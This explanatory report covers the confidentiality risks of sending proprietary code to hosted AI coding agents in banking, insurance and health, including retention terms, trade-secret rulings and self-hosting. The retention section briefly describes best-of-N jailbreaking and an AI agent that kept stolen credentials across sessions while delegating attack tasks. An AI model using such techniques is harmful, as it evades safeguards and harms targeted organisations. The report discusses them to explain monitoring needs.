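# Sending Proprietary Source Code to Hosted AI Tools: Confidentiality Risks and Self-Hosting in Banking, Insurance and Health

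## What leaves a company when an AI tool reads its private code?

AI coding tools use large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text and code, to write, review and repair software. The best-known, such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, work inside an engineer's editor or terminal and read the company's files so that their answers fit its systems. Most are hosted, meaning the model runs on servers that the vendor or its suppliers control, so the tool has to send them the code. A self-hosted tool runs both its software and its model on infrastructure that the customer controls. Self-hosting usually relies on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

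A company normally keeps its code in private repositories, which store the files and a record of every past change. For a bank, an insurer or a hospital group, that code is both a trade secret and a fairly detailed description of the systems that hold accounts, claims and medical records.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a payments test at a bank began to fail overnight. An engineer opens a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps with little supervision, and asks it in one sentence to find and fix the fault. The example is hypothetical, but it reflects how current products work.

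The sentence an engineer types to an AI coding agent is a small part of what leaves the company. The agent's software wraps it in a prompt, which is everything the model receives in one request: standing instructions, a description of the commands the model may call, notes about the project and often the open file. The model's first reply is usually a command to run. If the task is to fix a failing test, the software runs the test on the engineer's laptop, adds the stack trace (the chain of functions that were active when the test broke) to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. Further commands search for the function named in the trace, then read the files that the search found, the configuration that the test loads and the version history, which shows what a colleague changed yesterday. The software adds each result to the prompt. The engineer chose none of these files and may never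 look at them.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 real coding sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A single user request set off an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. The most common tool call in both products was running a shell command, and whatever a command prints goes into the prompt. If a failing test prints a customer's record, that record leaves the company, and so does any password in a configuration file that a command prints.

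Products differ in where they build the prompt. Claude Code runs locally and sends prompts out under TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Cursor finishes building the prompt on its own servers, even for customers who supply their own key to a model developer's service, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. When customers of Zed, another editor, use their own key, the data goes straight to the model developer, according to Zed's *Subprocessor List* of March 2026. Switching between two similar-looking editors could therefore change the number of companies that handle the code.

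TLS encryption ends at the edge of the vendor's network, and the machine that decrypts the prompt may belong to another company. For its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI has the network company Cloudflare decrypt requests inside the chosen region. Once decrypted, the prompt is readable text on its way to a model.

Some data may remain after the tool responds. OpenAI says it may store abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and responses, and "application state", such as stored conversations and uploaded files. It may also keep encrypted tensors, the model's intermediate calculations on the prompt, for up to a day so that the next call can reuse them. How long the logs are kept depends on the contract. Some customers have zero data retention, a vendor's commitment not to keep prompts or answers after processing them, but Anthropic may still keep their sessions if it flags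 them for policy violations. Claude Code also saves a plain-text transcript of the session on the user's laptop.

The bank may have the least complete record of what it sent. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents at the software company JetBrains, where an internal gateway logged 3.1 million agent calls in about six weeks. The gateway recorded the time, model and token count of each call, but not what the call was about. Few companies record session content, and model providers do not share it by default. A bank in that position could tell an auditor how much text it sent on a given day, but not which files the text came from.

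An AI tool may also leave an index of the repository on the vendor's servers, though accounts of this go out of date quickly. Cursor used to build one. Stribling, in *Securely indexing large codebases*, describes a process that uploaded every file of a codebase new to Cursor, split it into pieces and computed embeddings, which are lists of numbers that capture meaning well enough for search. Cursor stored the embeddings rather than the code, but Willison (2025) quoted the company's concession that an intruder in that database could "learn things about the indexed codebases". When Alphayellowcat asked, in *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, where the feature had gone, Cursor staff replied that they were winding it down. By August 2026 the agent was searching an index stored only on the engineer's machine. This removes one bulk copy of the repository,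 but the files that the agent opens still leave the company.

### Why encryption does not hide code from the host

Vendors commonly offer encryption in transit and at rest. Encryption in transit stops outsiders from reading the prompt on the network, and encryption at rest protects copies on disk if someone steals the disk or gains access to the storage. Neither protects the prompt during inference, when the model processes it to produce an answer.

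An ordinary model cannot work on encrypted text. The host's software splits the decrypted prompt into tokens, which are short fragments of text, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each number and passes the vectors through its layers. The host has both the numbers and the vocabulary, so it can recover the text. *NOIR* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the cloud provider observes both the client's prompts and the code that comes back. It models the provider as "honest-but-curious", meaning that the provider follows the agreed procedure but reads what passes through it.

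Customer-managed keys, which the customer controls and can withdraw, protect only stored data. A bank that withdraws its key can make stored copies unreadable, but the host still had the prompt in readable form while the model was processing it. During that processing, the bank relies on the host's access controls and contract to keep the host's staff from seeing its code.

### How much an agent sends

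Completion plug-ins, the older kind of AI coding tool, suggest the next few lines as the engineer types. They send the text around the cursor, perhaps with some snippets from neighbouring files. An agent sends the full history of its session on every round, and that history keeps growing. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents fixing real software bugs used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, mostly because of this resending.

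The payments bug can be worked through with numbers. *n* is the number of model calls, *P* the size of the first prompt and *g* the growth per call. The total sent is then

*nP* + *g* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The value of *n* is 24, the average number of agent turns in a Claude Code session in *TraceDance* (2026), counting each turn as one model call. The value of *g*, 1,800 tokens, is close to the average growth per call that Zhu and colleagues measured. The first prompt is assumed to hold 20,000 tokens. The total is 480,000 + 496,800, or about 977,000 tokens. The last prompt holds 61,400 tokens, close to the 62,309 that *TraceDance* reports for the final turn.

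The rest of the comparison assumes ten tokens per line of code, a repository of 200,000 lines, and that what the agent adds after the first prompt is half source code and half test output, version history and the model's own text. All the figures for the plug-in are assumptions.

| | Completion plug-in | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for the task | 60 | 24 |
| Tokens per request | 2,000 | 20,000, rising to 61,400 |
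| Tokens sent in total | 120,000 | about 977,000 |
| Distinct lines of source sent | about 600 | about 2,000 |
| Share of the repository | 0.3% | 1% |

Token totals exaggerate the difference in exposure, since most of the agent's million tokens are the same text sent repeatedly. Confidentiality depends on the amount of distinct text sent, and the agent sends closer to three or four times as much of that as a plug-in. The agent also sends more kinds of material, including stack traces, configuration and command output, which a plug-in does not normally send.

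Other evidence suggests that 2,000 lines is the right order of magnitude, if a little high. *ContextBench* (2026) had experts mark the code needed to resolve 1,136 real issues, which came to about four files and 460 lines per task. Five agents found roughly half of those lines. Only 20% to 32% of the lines they opened were needed, so most of the code that leaves the company is irrelevant to the fix. These figures imply that an agent opens between 700 and 1,400 lines per task.

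Long sessions raise the token count. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed sampled GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026, covering 13 million sessions, 761 million model calls and 95 trillion tokens. The averages are about 58 calls per session and 125,000 tokens per call, or about seven million tokens per session, compared with one million in the example.

The share of a repository exposed grows as a team runs more tasks. If each task exposed a random 1% of the repository, a hundred tasks would expose about 63% of it. Real tasks often use the same files, so the true share is probably lower, but for a payments team those files contain the payments code.

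### Plug-ins, review bots and agents

A completion plug-in sends code out only while someone is typing, and most of that code comes from files the engineer has open. This makes the exposure from a plug-in the easiest to understand and limit, for instance by switching it off in sensitive folders.

A code review bot runs automatically. The company connects it to the service that stores its repositories and gives it an access token, which works until it expires or someone revokes it. Whenever an engineer proposes a change, the bot fetches the change and the surrounding code, sends them to a model and posts comments. Each review may send only a small amount of code, but the bot could expose everything the token can reach, which may be every repository the company owns if an administrator granted access to all of them during installation.

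Buyers should distinguish between local and cloud agents. A local agent reads files on the engineer's machine and sends what it reads, as in the payments example. A cloud agent starts from a full copy of the repository. Claude Code on the web clones the repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and Slack's *Cursor* listing describes an agent that takes a request from a chat channel, works on the repository in a remote machine and returns a proposed change. The 1% estimate does not apply to cloud agents, because the whole repository has left the company before the first model call. Anthropic limits the copy to the repository in which the user starts the session, and keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine.

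### Who receives the code, and under which form of deployment

Up to four kinds of company may handle a prompt. The tool vendor makes the editor, bot or agent. The model developer trained the model and often runs it. A cloud provider owns the underlying machines, and some tool vendors also use specialist inference firms; Cursor names Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks. The fourth kind runs connected services. According to Cursor, when a user asks for a web search, a model writes the query based on the conversation and the current file, and the search supplier Exa receives that query. OpenAI points out that outside tools connected to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, keep data under their own terms.

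How many of these parties are involved depends mostly on where the software runs. In the table, "can read" means that a party is technically able to read the code, whether or not it does so or the contract would allow it.

| Form of deployment | Where the tool and model run | Who can read the code |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted | Servers of the tool vendor and its suppliers | Tool vendor, model developer, their cloud providers, connected services |
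| Customer's cloud account | The model runs as a managed service of a cloud provider, under the customer's account | Cloud provider; the model developer if the service forwards requests to it; the tool vendor if prompts pass through its servers |
| Private cloud | Tool and model both run in the customer's own isolated account, on rented machines | Customer's administrators; the cloud provider, which controls the hardware |
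| On-premises | The customer's own machines | Customer's staff; outsiders only if some component sends data out |
| Air-gapped | The customer's own machines, on a network with no internet connection | People with access to that network |

Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI both sell access to Claude under the customer's cloud account, with customer-managed keys for stored data. Microsoft Foundry does too, but Anthropic notes that Foundry requests go to Anthropic's own infrastructure, so choosing Foundry would not keep a bank's code within Microsoft's cloud. Whichever cloud runs the model, Claude Code also sends a site's hostname to Anthropic for a safety check before fetching a web page, unless an administrator turns the check off.

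An on-premises setup can run on modest hardware. A tutorial from NVIDIA shows how to run StarCoder2-7B, a small open-weight model, on one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory and point the editor at a local address, so that completions never need the internet. A model of that size suits an editor plug-in, but an agent that can trace a payments bug through a dozen files generally needs a much larger model and much more hardware.

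## What do developers and compliance teams fear, and what do they stand to lose?

Sending code to a vendor and its suppliers can harm a company in several ways, and people who object on "confidentiality" grounds do not always mean the same one. The table lists six kinds of loss, using the payments team's repository as the example.

| Kind of loss | Example in the payments repository | Who could exploit it | What the bank could do afterwards |
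|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The rules that score a transfer for fraud | A competitor | Sue, but not restore the secrecy |
| Secrets left in code | A database password in a configuration file | Anyone who obtains it | Replace the password and look for misuse |
| A map of weaknesses | A function that skips an access check | An attacker | Fix the flaw, if the bank knows about it |
| Personal data | Real customers' details in a test file or log | A fraudster | Warn the customers |
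| Code licensed from others | A supplier's module for interbank transfers | The supplier, in a lawsuit | Negotiate with the supplier |
| Business know-how | An engineer's corrections to the agent's work | The vendor, if it learns from them | Change vendor, too late for anything already learned |

To software engineers, a secret is a password, token or key that gives access to a system. In law, a trade secret is valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. A leaked password is the more urgent problem, but a bank can usually replace it quickly, whereas it cannot take back what a competitor has learned about its fraud scoring.

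The loss from exposing security flaws is harder to estimate. Anyone with the source code can take their time searching it for flaws without touching the bank's network, where someone might notice. Nguyen and colleagues argue that leaked code does far more damage than other leaked text, partly because it can expose flaws that nobody has fixed. The damage depends on who sees the code, since a copy in a vendor's logs helps an attacker only if the attacker gets into those logs.

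Test files and logs may contain real records, because made-up records tend to miss the unusual cases that break software. Sending these files to a vendor raises privacy concerns as well as commercial ones, and in a US hospital, HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, can also apply.

Using hosted AI tools on licensed code can breach a company's agreements with its suppliers. A bank may hold a supplier's source code under an agreement that limits who can see it. If an agent opens that code while tracing a bug, the bank may have broken the agreement even if the AI vendor keeps its promise to delete everything immediately.

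### What makes code a trade secret

Copyright protects the wording of a program, while trade-secret law can protect the method behind it without registration. In the US, owners can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) or similar state laws. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026), the information must not be generally known or easy to work out by legitimate means, it must have economic value because others do not know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) has much the same three conditions, and judges the owner's precautions by the circumstances.

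An owner who sues over a trade secret has to say exactly what the secret is, and describing what the software does is not enough. Next Payment Solutions, which had built an appointment-scheduling tool for CLEAResult, lost on this point in 2026 before the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court (Thompson Hine, *Trade Secret Quarterly*, 2026). According to JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*, the appeals ruling cited the lower court's comparison with someone who reports the theft of a pie recipe but never identifies the recipe.

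Much of a bank's repository would probably fail the other conditions. Open-source libraries are public, and so are many standard ways of connecting systems. In June 2025 a federal court in Nevada rejected a software company's claim, in a suit against a flood-insurance services firm, that its application programming interface (the commands other programs use to call its software) was a trade secret. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) describes that ruling and also a retrial the same month in which the owner, the health-insurance software maker TriZetto, won $70 million in compensatory damages.

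AI may also reduce how much of a codebase trade secret law protects, even if the company never sends its code anywhere. If a model can reconstruct a method from public sources, a court may consider the method easy to work out and therefore unprotected. According to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026), no reported decision had settled this by April 2026. The article predicts that courts will treat discovery through AI like discovery through patents or trade journals.

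The owner then has to show that someone acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly. Reverse engineering and independent development are generally legal. A company can lose control of its whole codebase and still have no claim against the rival it suspects. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over the departure of eight engineers and executives. One of the engineers had reportedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News reported that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims in February 2026, writing that "mere possession of trade secrets" was not enough. xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the theft or that the engineers used the code there. Lin dismissed the suit again in June without letting xAI amend it again, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

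### A personal account compared with a business contract

A company that uses hosted tools is most at risk of failing the "reasonable measures" condition for trade secret protection. According to the National Law Review, courts have traditionally counted confidentiality agreements, physical access controls and staff training as such measures. Most companies' confidentiality agreements and employee handbooks predate generative AI, according to Phelps Dunbar's *Protecting Company Trade Secrets in the Age of AI* (2025), so they may not cover what an engineer can paste into a chatbot.

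Suppose the bank's approved agent is down and the engineer pastes the failing payments module into a personal ChatGPT account. The closest ruling is *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, from January 2026. Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, accused OpenAI of stealing "frameworks" she had developed in ChatGPT. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim because she had not alleged any measures to keep the frameworks secret, and had disclosed them by accepting OpenAI's terms. The judge relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision under which an owner who discloses a trade secret to someone with no duty of confidentiality loses the property right in it. Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the output, but the judge held that ownership was irrelevant because the law protects only information that is actually secret.

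This was an easy case because Trinidad had no lawyer and described no precautions. A bank would have many precautions to describe, but its opponent could still use the principle behind the ruling, which is old and does not depend on AI.

A month later, in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a former executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to prepare reports on his defence, and the FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. One reason for the ruling was that Anthropic's consumer privacy policy let the company train on inputs and outputs and disclose them to third parties, including regulators, so Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. The case concerned privilege, but trade-secret protection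 also depends on whether the recipient had to keep the information confidential.

Two other rulings from early 2026 look more lenient. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado found that using a consumer AI tool does not automatically end all confidentiality, comparing it to email that passes through Google's servers. The court cited a Michigan decision, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which treated ChatGPT as a tool and not a person to whom information is disclosed. Both cases, however, concerned "work product", the protection for material a party prepares for a lawsuit. A party usually loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way that makes an opponent likely to get it. Trade secret protection is easier to lose, since disclosure to anyone without a duty of confidentiality can end it. The Colorado judge still barred the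 plaintiff from putting the other side's confidential information, including trade secrets, into the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

None of these rulings decides what happens when a company sends code under a business contract. McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn't Privileged* (2026) notes that *Heppner* does not address secure enterprise AI. IPWatchdog calls it an open question whether an enterprise licence alone is a reasonable measure, though it sees legal support for the idea. A contract that bars the vendor from training on the code or disclosing it is much like a non-disclosure agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted. An opponent could argue that the vendor still keeps some data to check for abuse, even under zero data retention. IPWatchdog expects judges to consider more than the contract, including who had access to the tool, what the company let them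 enter and whether it trained its staff.

Ropes & Gray lists contract terms that reduce the risk: no training on customer data, limits on human review, a duty of confidentiality, and rights to delete and audit. The firm gives local deployment as an alternative. Some courts now set similar limits on how litigants may handle each other's documents. In July 2025 a Minnesota court barred confidential data from generative AI platforms with no exceptions. The Colorado court's March 2026 order instead allows a tool if the contract forbids its provider to store inputs, train on them or disclose them to third parties, according to the law firm Fredrikson. A bank that receives another company's source code in a lawsuit could face either kind of order, so its own AI contract might not be enough.

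Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* warns that checking whether a provider has kept rights in the data means reading its terms of service, which may be ambiguous and which the provider may be able to change on its own.

The engineer with the personal account falls between these cases. IPWatchdog warns that employees who accept consumer terms can unknowingly bind their employer to training on its data. But Trinidad and Heppner each disclosed their own information, and neither broke an employer's rule. The legal test requires only reasonable precautions, so a bank that supplied an approved tool, banned personal accounts in writing and blocked them on its network would have a fair argument that one engineer's lapse did not end its protection. That argument would be much weaker if managers knew about the personal account use and let it continue.

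Some employers have rewritten their confidentiality agreements to cover the use of AI tools. Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* describes new clauses on personal accounts and on "memory export", which lets a departing employee move what an AI assistant has stored about their work to another service. If an employee breaks such a clause, the clause may later serve as evidence that the breach was deliberate.

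### Samsung's ban and the evidence on worry

In the best-known incident, in 2023, Samsung engineers put proprietary source code into ChatGPT to optimise it and check it for errors, and Samsung then banned employees from using the tool (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?*, 2026). This kind of leak is hard to prevent with rules aimed at thieves, because the engineers were trying to do their jobs better.

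IPWatchdog considers blanket bans unrealistic because employees will not give up tools that make them much more productive, and may hide their use. It recommends steering them towards platforms with confidentiality terms. A ban could leave a company worse off than an approved tool would if engineers switch to personal accounts where no confidentiality terms apply.

It is hard to say how common such leaks are, and some widely circulated percentages have weak sources. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, give two figures on how many companies fear or have suffered exposure through generative AI. They cite a CNBC news item, two web pages about the security of Microsoft's Copilot and an article about ChatGPT conversations appearing in Google search, none of which is a survey report.

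In September 2024, the Association of Corporate Counsel asked in-house lawyers which category of AI tools posed the greatest risk to attorney-client privilege. Generative AI was by far the most common answer, at 49%, according to Baker Botts' *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged*. The survey measured lawyers' opinions about legal privilege before coding agents were in wide use. It has little bearing on source code and none on what engineers do.

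More recent evidence on companies' attitudes comes mostly from interviews. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports executives' fears that their "secret sauce" will reach competitors, or that the AI companies will build competing products themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days, and a consultant told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". The consultant spoke anonymously because his firm works closely with Anthropic, so he has some reason to understate the anger. Rob Gregory, security chief of Optiv, a firm that advises companies on cybersecurity, called the risk of a model training on business data "unacceptable". A few such comments cannot show how widespread the view is.

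Companies' choice of models is a less direct sign of worry about confidentiality. By July 2026, open models handled 29% of the traffic through the AI gateway of Vercel, a web-hosting company, according to *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Nolan that companies were moving to open models to cut costs and gain transparency. Worry about confidentiality may explain part of the shift, but the Vercel figure doesn't show how much is due to that and how much to price.

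### What developers ask and what compliance officers ask

Developers tend to ask how the tool behaves, such as whether it will read the file with the database password or whether a setting can keep it out of one folder. The Cursor user who asked on the company's forum where the indexing settings had gone is typical. Some developers check for themselves. In July 2026 a security researcher took apart xAI's Grok Build and found that it had uploaded a codebase during a session that made no AI calls, according to Tunguz in *The Harness Is the New Battleground*. xAI has since disabled the feature.

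Compliance officers need to know who received the data, on what terms, and whether the company can prove it. V2X raised these questions in *Morgan v. V2X*, a discrimination suit brought by a former manager. When the company learned that he was using AI on the case documents, it asked the judge to make him name the tool. The judge agreed because V2X needed the name to work out whether its confidential information was at risk. V2X also proposed that nobody should use a tool on its data unless they had checked the security and contracts of any further provider that received it and could delete the data afterwards. It also wanted to ban the use of its data for training.

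The two sets of questions can have conflicting answers. A developer may be satisfied that the agent skipped the password file, while the compliance officer finds that the developer was using a personal account with no confidentiality terms. The reverse also happens when the contract with the AI provider is excellent but the agent sends a supplier's licensed module that the bank's contract with the supplier did not allow it to share. Usage logs that record only the size of each call, as at JetBrains, would not settle either problem.

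Expertise with code helps less than banks might hope, because programmers who can catch an AI agent's bad fix don't necessarily know which files the agent read to produce it. Risk.net's *Will generative AI crack the code for bank tech teams?* suggests that coding could be one of the easier uses of generative AI for banks to adopt, because programmers already understand algorithms and their limits. That is a good reason to trust them to catch mistakes in the agent's code.

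### The July 2026 warnings about know-how

Of the possible losses, business know-how drew the most public attention in 2026. An engineer might reject the agent's fix for the payments bug, explaining that the bank rounds interbank fees at the end of the day and not on each transfer. That correction may reveal more about how the bank works than the code does, and the engineer has typed it into the vendor's product.

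Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a general argument of this kind in a July blog post, writing that companies give up both money and the knowledge they must reveal to make AI useful. Models learn from the prompts people write, the tools that agents use and "especially the corrections people make when the model is wrong". Nadella called this a "reverse information paradox", according to ITPro's *A company should be able to use a model*. The name refers to the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that sellers of knowledge risk giving it away by showing it to buyers. Nadella argues that with AI, the buyer is the one who gives knowledge away.

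About a week earlier, Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, had said more bluntly on CNBC that the leading AI companies "are stealing the weights & alpha of my business", according to Tunguz. "Alpha" here means whatever gives a firm its edge. Nolan reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, called Karp "exactly right".

Both executives' companies sell the remedy. Nadella recommends that companies keep their own data in private cloud environments and add software that lets them switch between models, and Microsoft sells both. Palantir's Foundry platform offers access to any model without exposing a customer's know-how. In a CNN interview later in July, Nadella said that a firm without this kind of control "will not remain a firm". *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out* (Landymore, 2026) notes that Microsoft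 would gain if more companies ran open-weight models on its cloud. But Microsoft also has a stake in proprietary models, since it had committed $5 billion to Anthropic, which pledged to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Quartz (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic say that they do not train their models on enterprise data, though they have an obvious interest in saying so because they compete for customers who worry about it. If their claim is true, it answers most of Nadella's argument, which depends on models learning from what customers type. But security experts told Forlini that AI companies might still use insights into how customers work to improve future models, without training directly on the data. For example, a vendor could decide what to build next by counting which tasks agents fail at, without copying any customer's code.

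The strongest form of Karp's accusation would also be hard to prove in court. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that the judge dismissed xAI's suit without reaching the question of how xAI could show that OpenAI had used its secrets. A bank that suspected its vendor would have the same difficulty, because a model that knew the bank's rounding rule might have learned it from another bank or a textbook, or simply guessed it. In practice, the bank's protection therefore depends mostly on what the vendor agrees to before the bank sends any code, and on whether the bank can check that the vendor is complying.

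## What do vendors promise about keeping code and training on it?

A bank that negotiates with an AI vendor may obtain four promises about its code. The vendor may promise not to train its models on the code, to delete its copies within a set time, to stop its staff from reading them, or to keep the code in a particular country. Buyers often confuse these promises, but a vendor can make any one of them without making the others.

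| Promise | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| No training | A future model learning from the bank's code | Storing the code and letting staff read it |
| Limited storage | Old prompts building up on the vendor's servers | Reading the code until the deletion date, or later under an exception |
| No human review | The vendor's employees reading the code | Storing it and scanning it with software |
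| Fixed location | Storage, and sometimes processing, in other countries | Keeping it for years within the chosen country |

Business customers get the no-training promise most easily. OpenAI has applied it to data sent through its API since 1 March 2023, unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic repeated it in September 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Opting out of training does not remove what a model has already learned, according to the privacy company Incogni, cited in CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*. If an engineer pastes the payments module into a personal account and opts out afterwards, the code may already have been used for training.

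Promises about location often cover storage but not processing. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose among ten regions for storing data, but it runs models inside the chosen region only in the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. If a British bank picks the UK region, OpenAI stores its code in the UK but may process and briefly store it elsewhere. The promise doesn't cover account details or usage statistics.

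### Personal and business accounts

Two engineers using the same tool can be on different terms because they signed in differently. The terms below applied to Claude Code in late 2026, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

| How the engineer connects | Does zero data retention (ZDR) apply? |
|---|---|
| Personal plan (Free, Pro, Max or Ultra) | No |
| Team plan | No |
| Enterprise plan | Only if the account qualifies and Anthropic turns on a separate offer for Claude Code |
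| API key from a business organisation | Yes, if that organisation has a ZDR agreement |
| Amazon Bedrock, or Claude run by Google | The cloud provider's settings decide |

Anthropic turns on ZDR for one organisation at a time, meaning one account in its console. If the bank creates a second organisation for a new team, that team has no ZDR until Anthropic enables it there. The agreement does not cover usage statistics if the company has left Claude Code's metrics logging on.

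ZDR can also conflict with the bank's own need for records. Anthropic's Compliance API gives a company access to records of its employees' use, including transcripts of Claude Code sessions. These transcripts are stored for six years by default, or for whatever finite period the company has set. The API does not capture local sessions that have ZDR, so a compliance officer who wants to know which files an agent sent has to choose between letting Anthropic store the transcripts and using ZDR while building a record in-house.

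Anthropic's ZDR does not cover data processed by third-party tools such as GitHub Copilot or Cursor, so buying one adds another contract. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer ZDR on its strongest models to their eligible business customers, under agreed terms. The bank would have to ask the tool's vendor whether the plan includes this.

### What one agent task leaves at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes storage rules for each of its interfaces, so a bank can work out what data OpenAI would store from a single task. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

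With OpenAI's approval, customers can use either of two controls, Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, to keep their content out of these logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring changes only the logs. ZDR also stops the main interfaces from saving responses, even when the customer's software requests it. The customer then becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

Suppose the bank's engineer fixes the failing payments test with an agent that calls OpenAI's Responses API 24 times, as in the earlier estimate. The engineer also uploads the specification for interbank messages as a file, lets the agent run the test in a container (a temporary, isolated computing environment) on OpenAI's servers, and connects the bank's bug tracker through MCP.

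| What the task produces | Default terms | With ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Nothing kept |
| Saved responses | At least 30 days | Nothing kept |
| Encrypted tensors cached from the prompt | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Uploaded specification | Until the bank deletes it | Until the bank deletes it |
| Files in the hosted container | Until the container expires or the bank deletes it | The same |
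| Data sent to the bug tracker | The bug tracker's own terms | The same |

Under the default terms, one log entry could expose most of the session, because the last prompt contains the history of all earlier calls.

ZDR removes the logs and saved responses, which hold most of the code, but the specification stays on OpenAI's servers until the bank deletes it. The bank could avoid most of the remaining storage by running the tests on its own machines and putting the specification's text directly into the prompt. It would also have to avoid OpenAI's interfaces for hosted agents, stored conversations and batches of requests, all of which keep data until the customer deletes it, even under ZDR.

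OpenAI can also replace ZDR with one of two forms of retention for a particular customer and model, after giving written notice. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and bars its staff from reading it unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI may impose if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its automated classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content. A bank that builds its controls around ZDR should decide beforehand what its engineers will do if it receives such a notice.

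Anthropic's ZDR has similar gaps. The company keeps data from batches of requests for 29 days and from its code-execution containers for up to 30, and it keeps uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. Customers cannot rely on the API to reject requests that use these features. However, if an organisation has signed up for Anthropic's health-data arrangement, the API returns an error when it uses a feature that the arrangement does not cover.

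The largest exception is for flagged sessions, whose prompts and answers Anthropic may keep for up to two years, whatever the customer's arrangement. A payments team's ordinary work is unlikely to be flagged, but a bank's security team's might be, since searching code for exploitable flaws can look much like preparing an attack. The security team's prompts would also describe the bank's weaknesses.

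### The dispute over 30-day retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required all prompts to these models, and their answers, to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Anthropic calls these and later models of similar ability "Covered Models". Customers with zero data retention (ZDR), many of them regulated companies, had to give it up or stay on older models. The rule changed nothing for personal accounts, because Anthropic already kept their prompts.

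Anthropic's stated reason was that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A filter that examines one request and then discards it would miss the pattern. Later evidence supports at least part of this argument. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic described an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The example comes from the company that wanted the data, but regardless of the source, deleted requests cannot be compared.

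Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to its risk report, quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Security analysts at Securosis objected most strongly to the effect on Amazon Bedrock, which they wrote had become a "passthrough". Companies had chosen Bedrock because it kept their data away from model developers. Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to withdraw both models for all users, citing a US export-control directive, according to InfoQ (2026). The withdrawal was unrelated to retention, and Fable 5 later returned.

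Regulated companies had practical reasons to refuse. According to Anthropic's account of what customers told it, a company that adds another supplier that stores its data has to notify its own customers, update contracts, and meet its internal rules on storage and audits. Some firms also restrict who may see confidential client information, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among those allowed. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the problem to privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, but that is probably too simple, since the GDPR allows a supplier to store data under a suitable contract.

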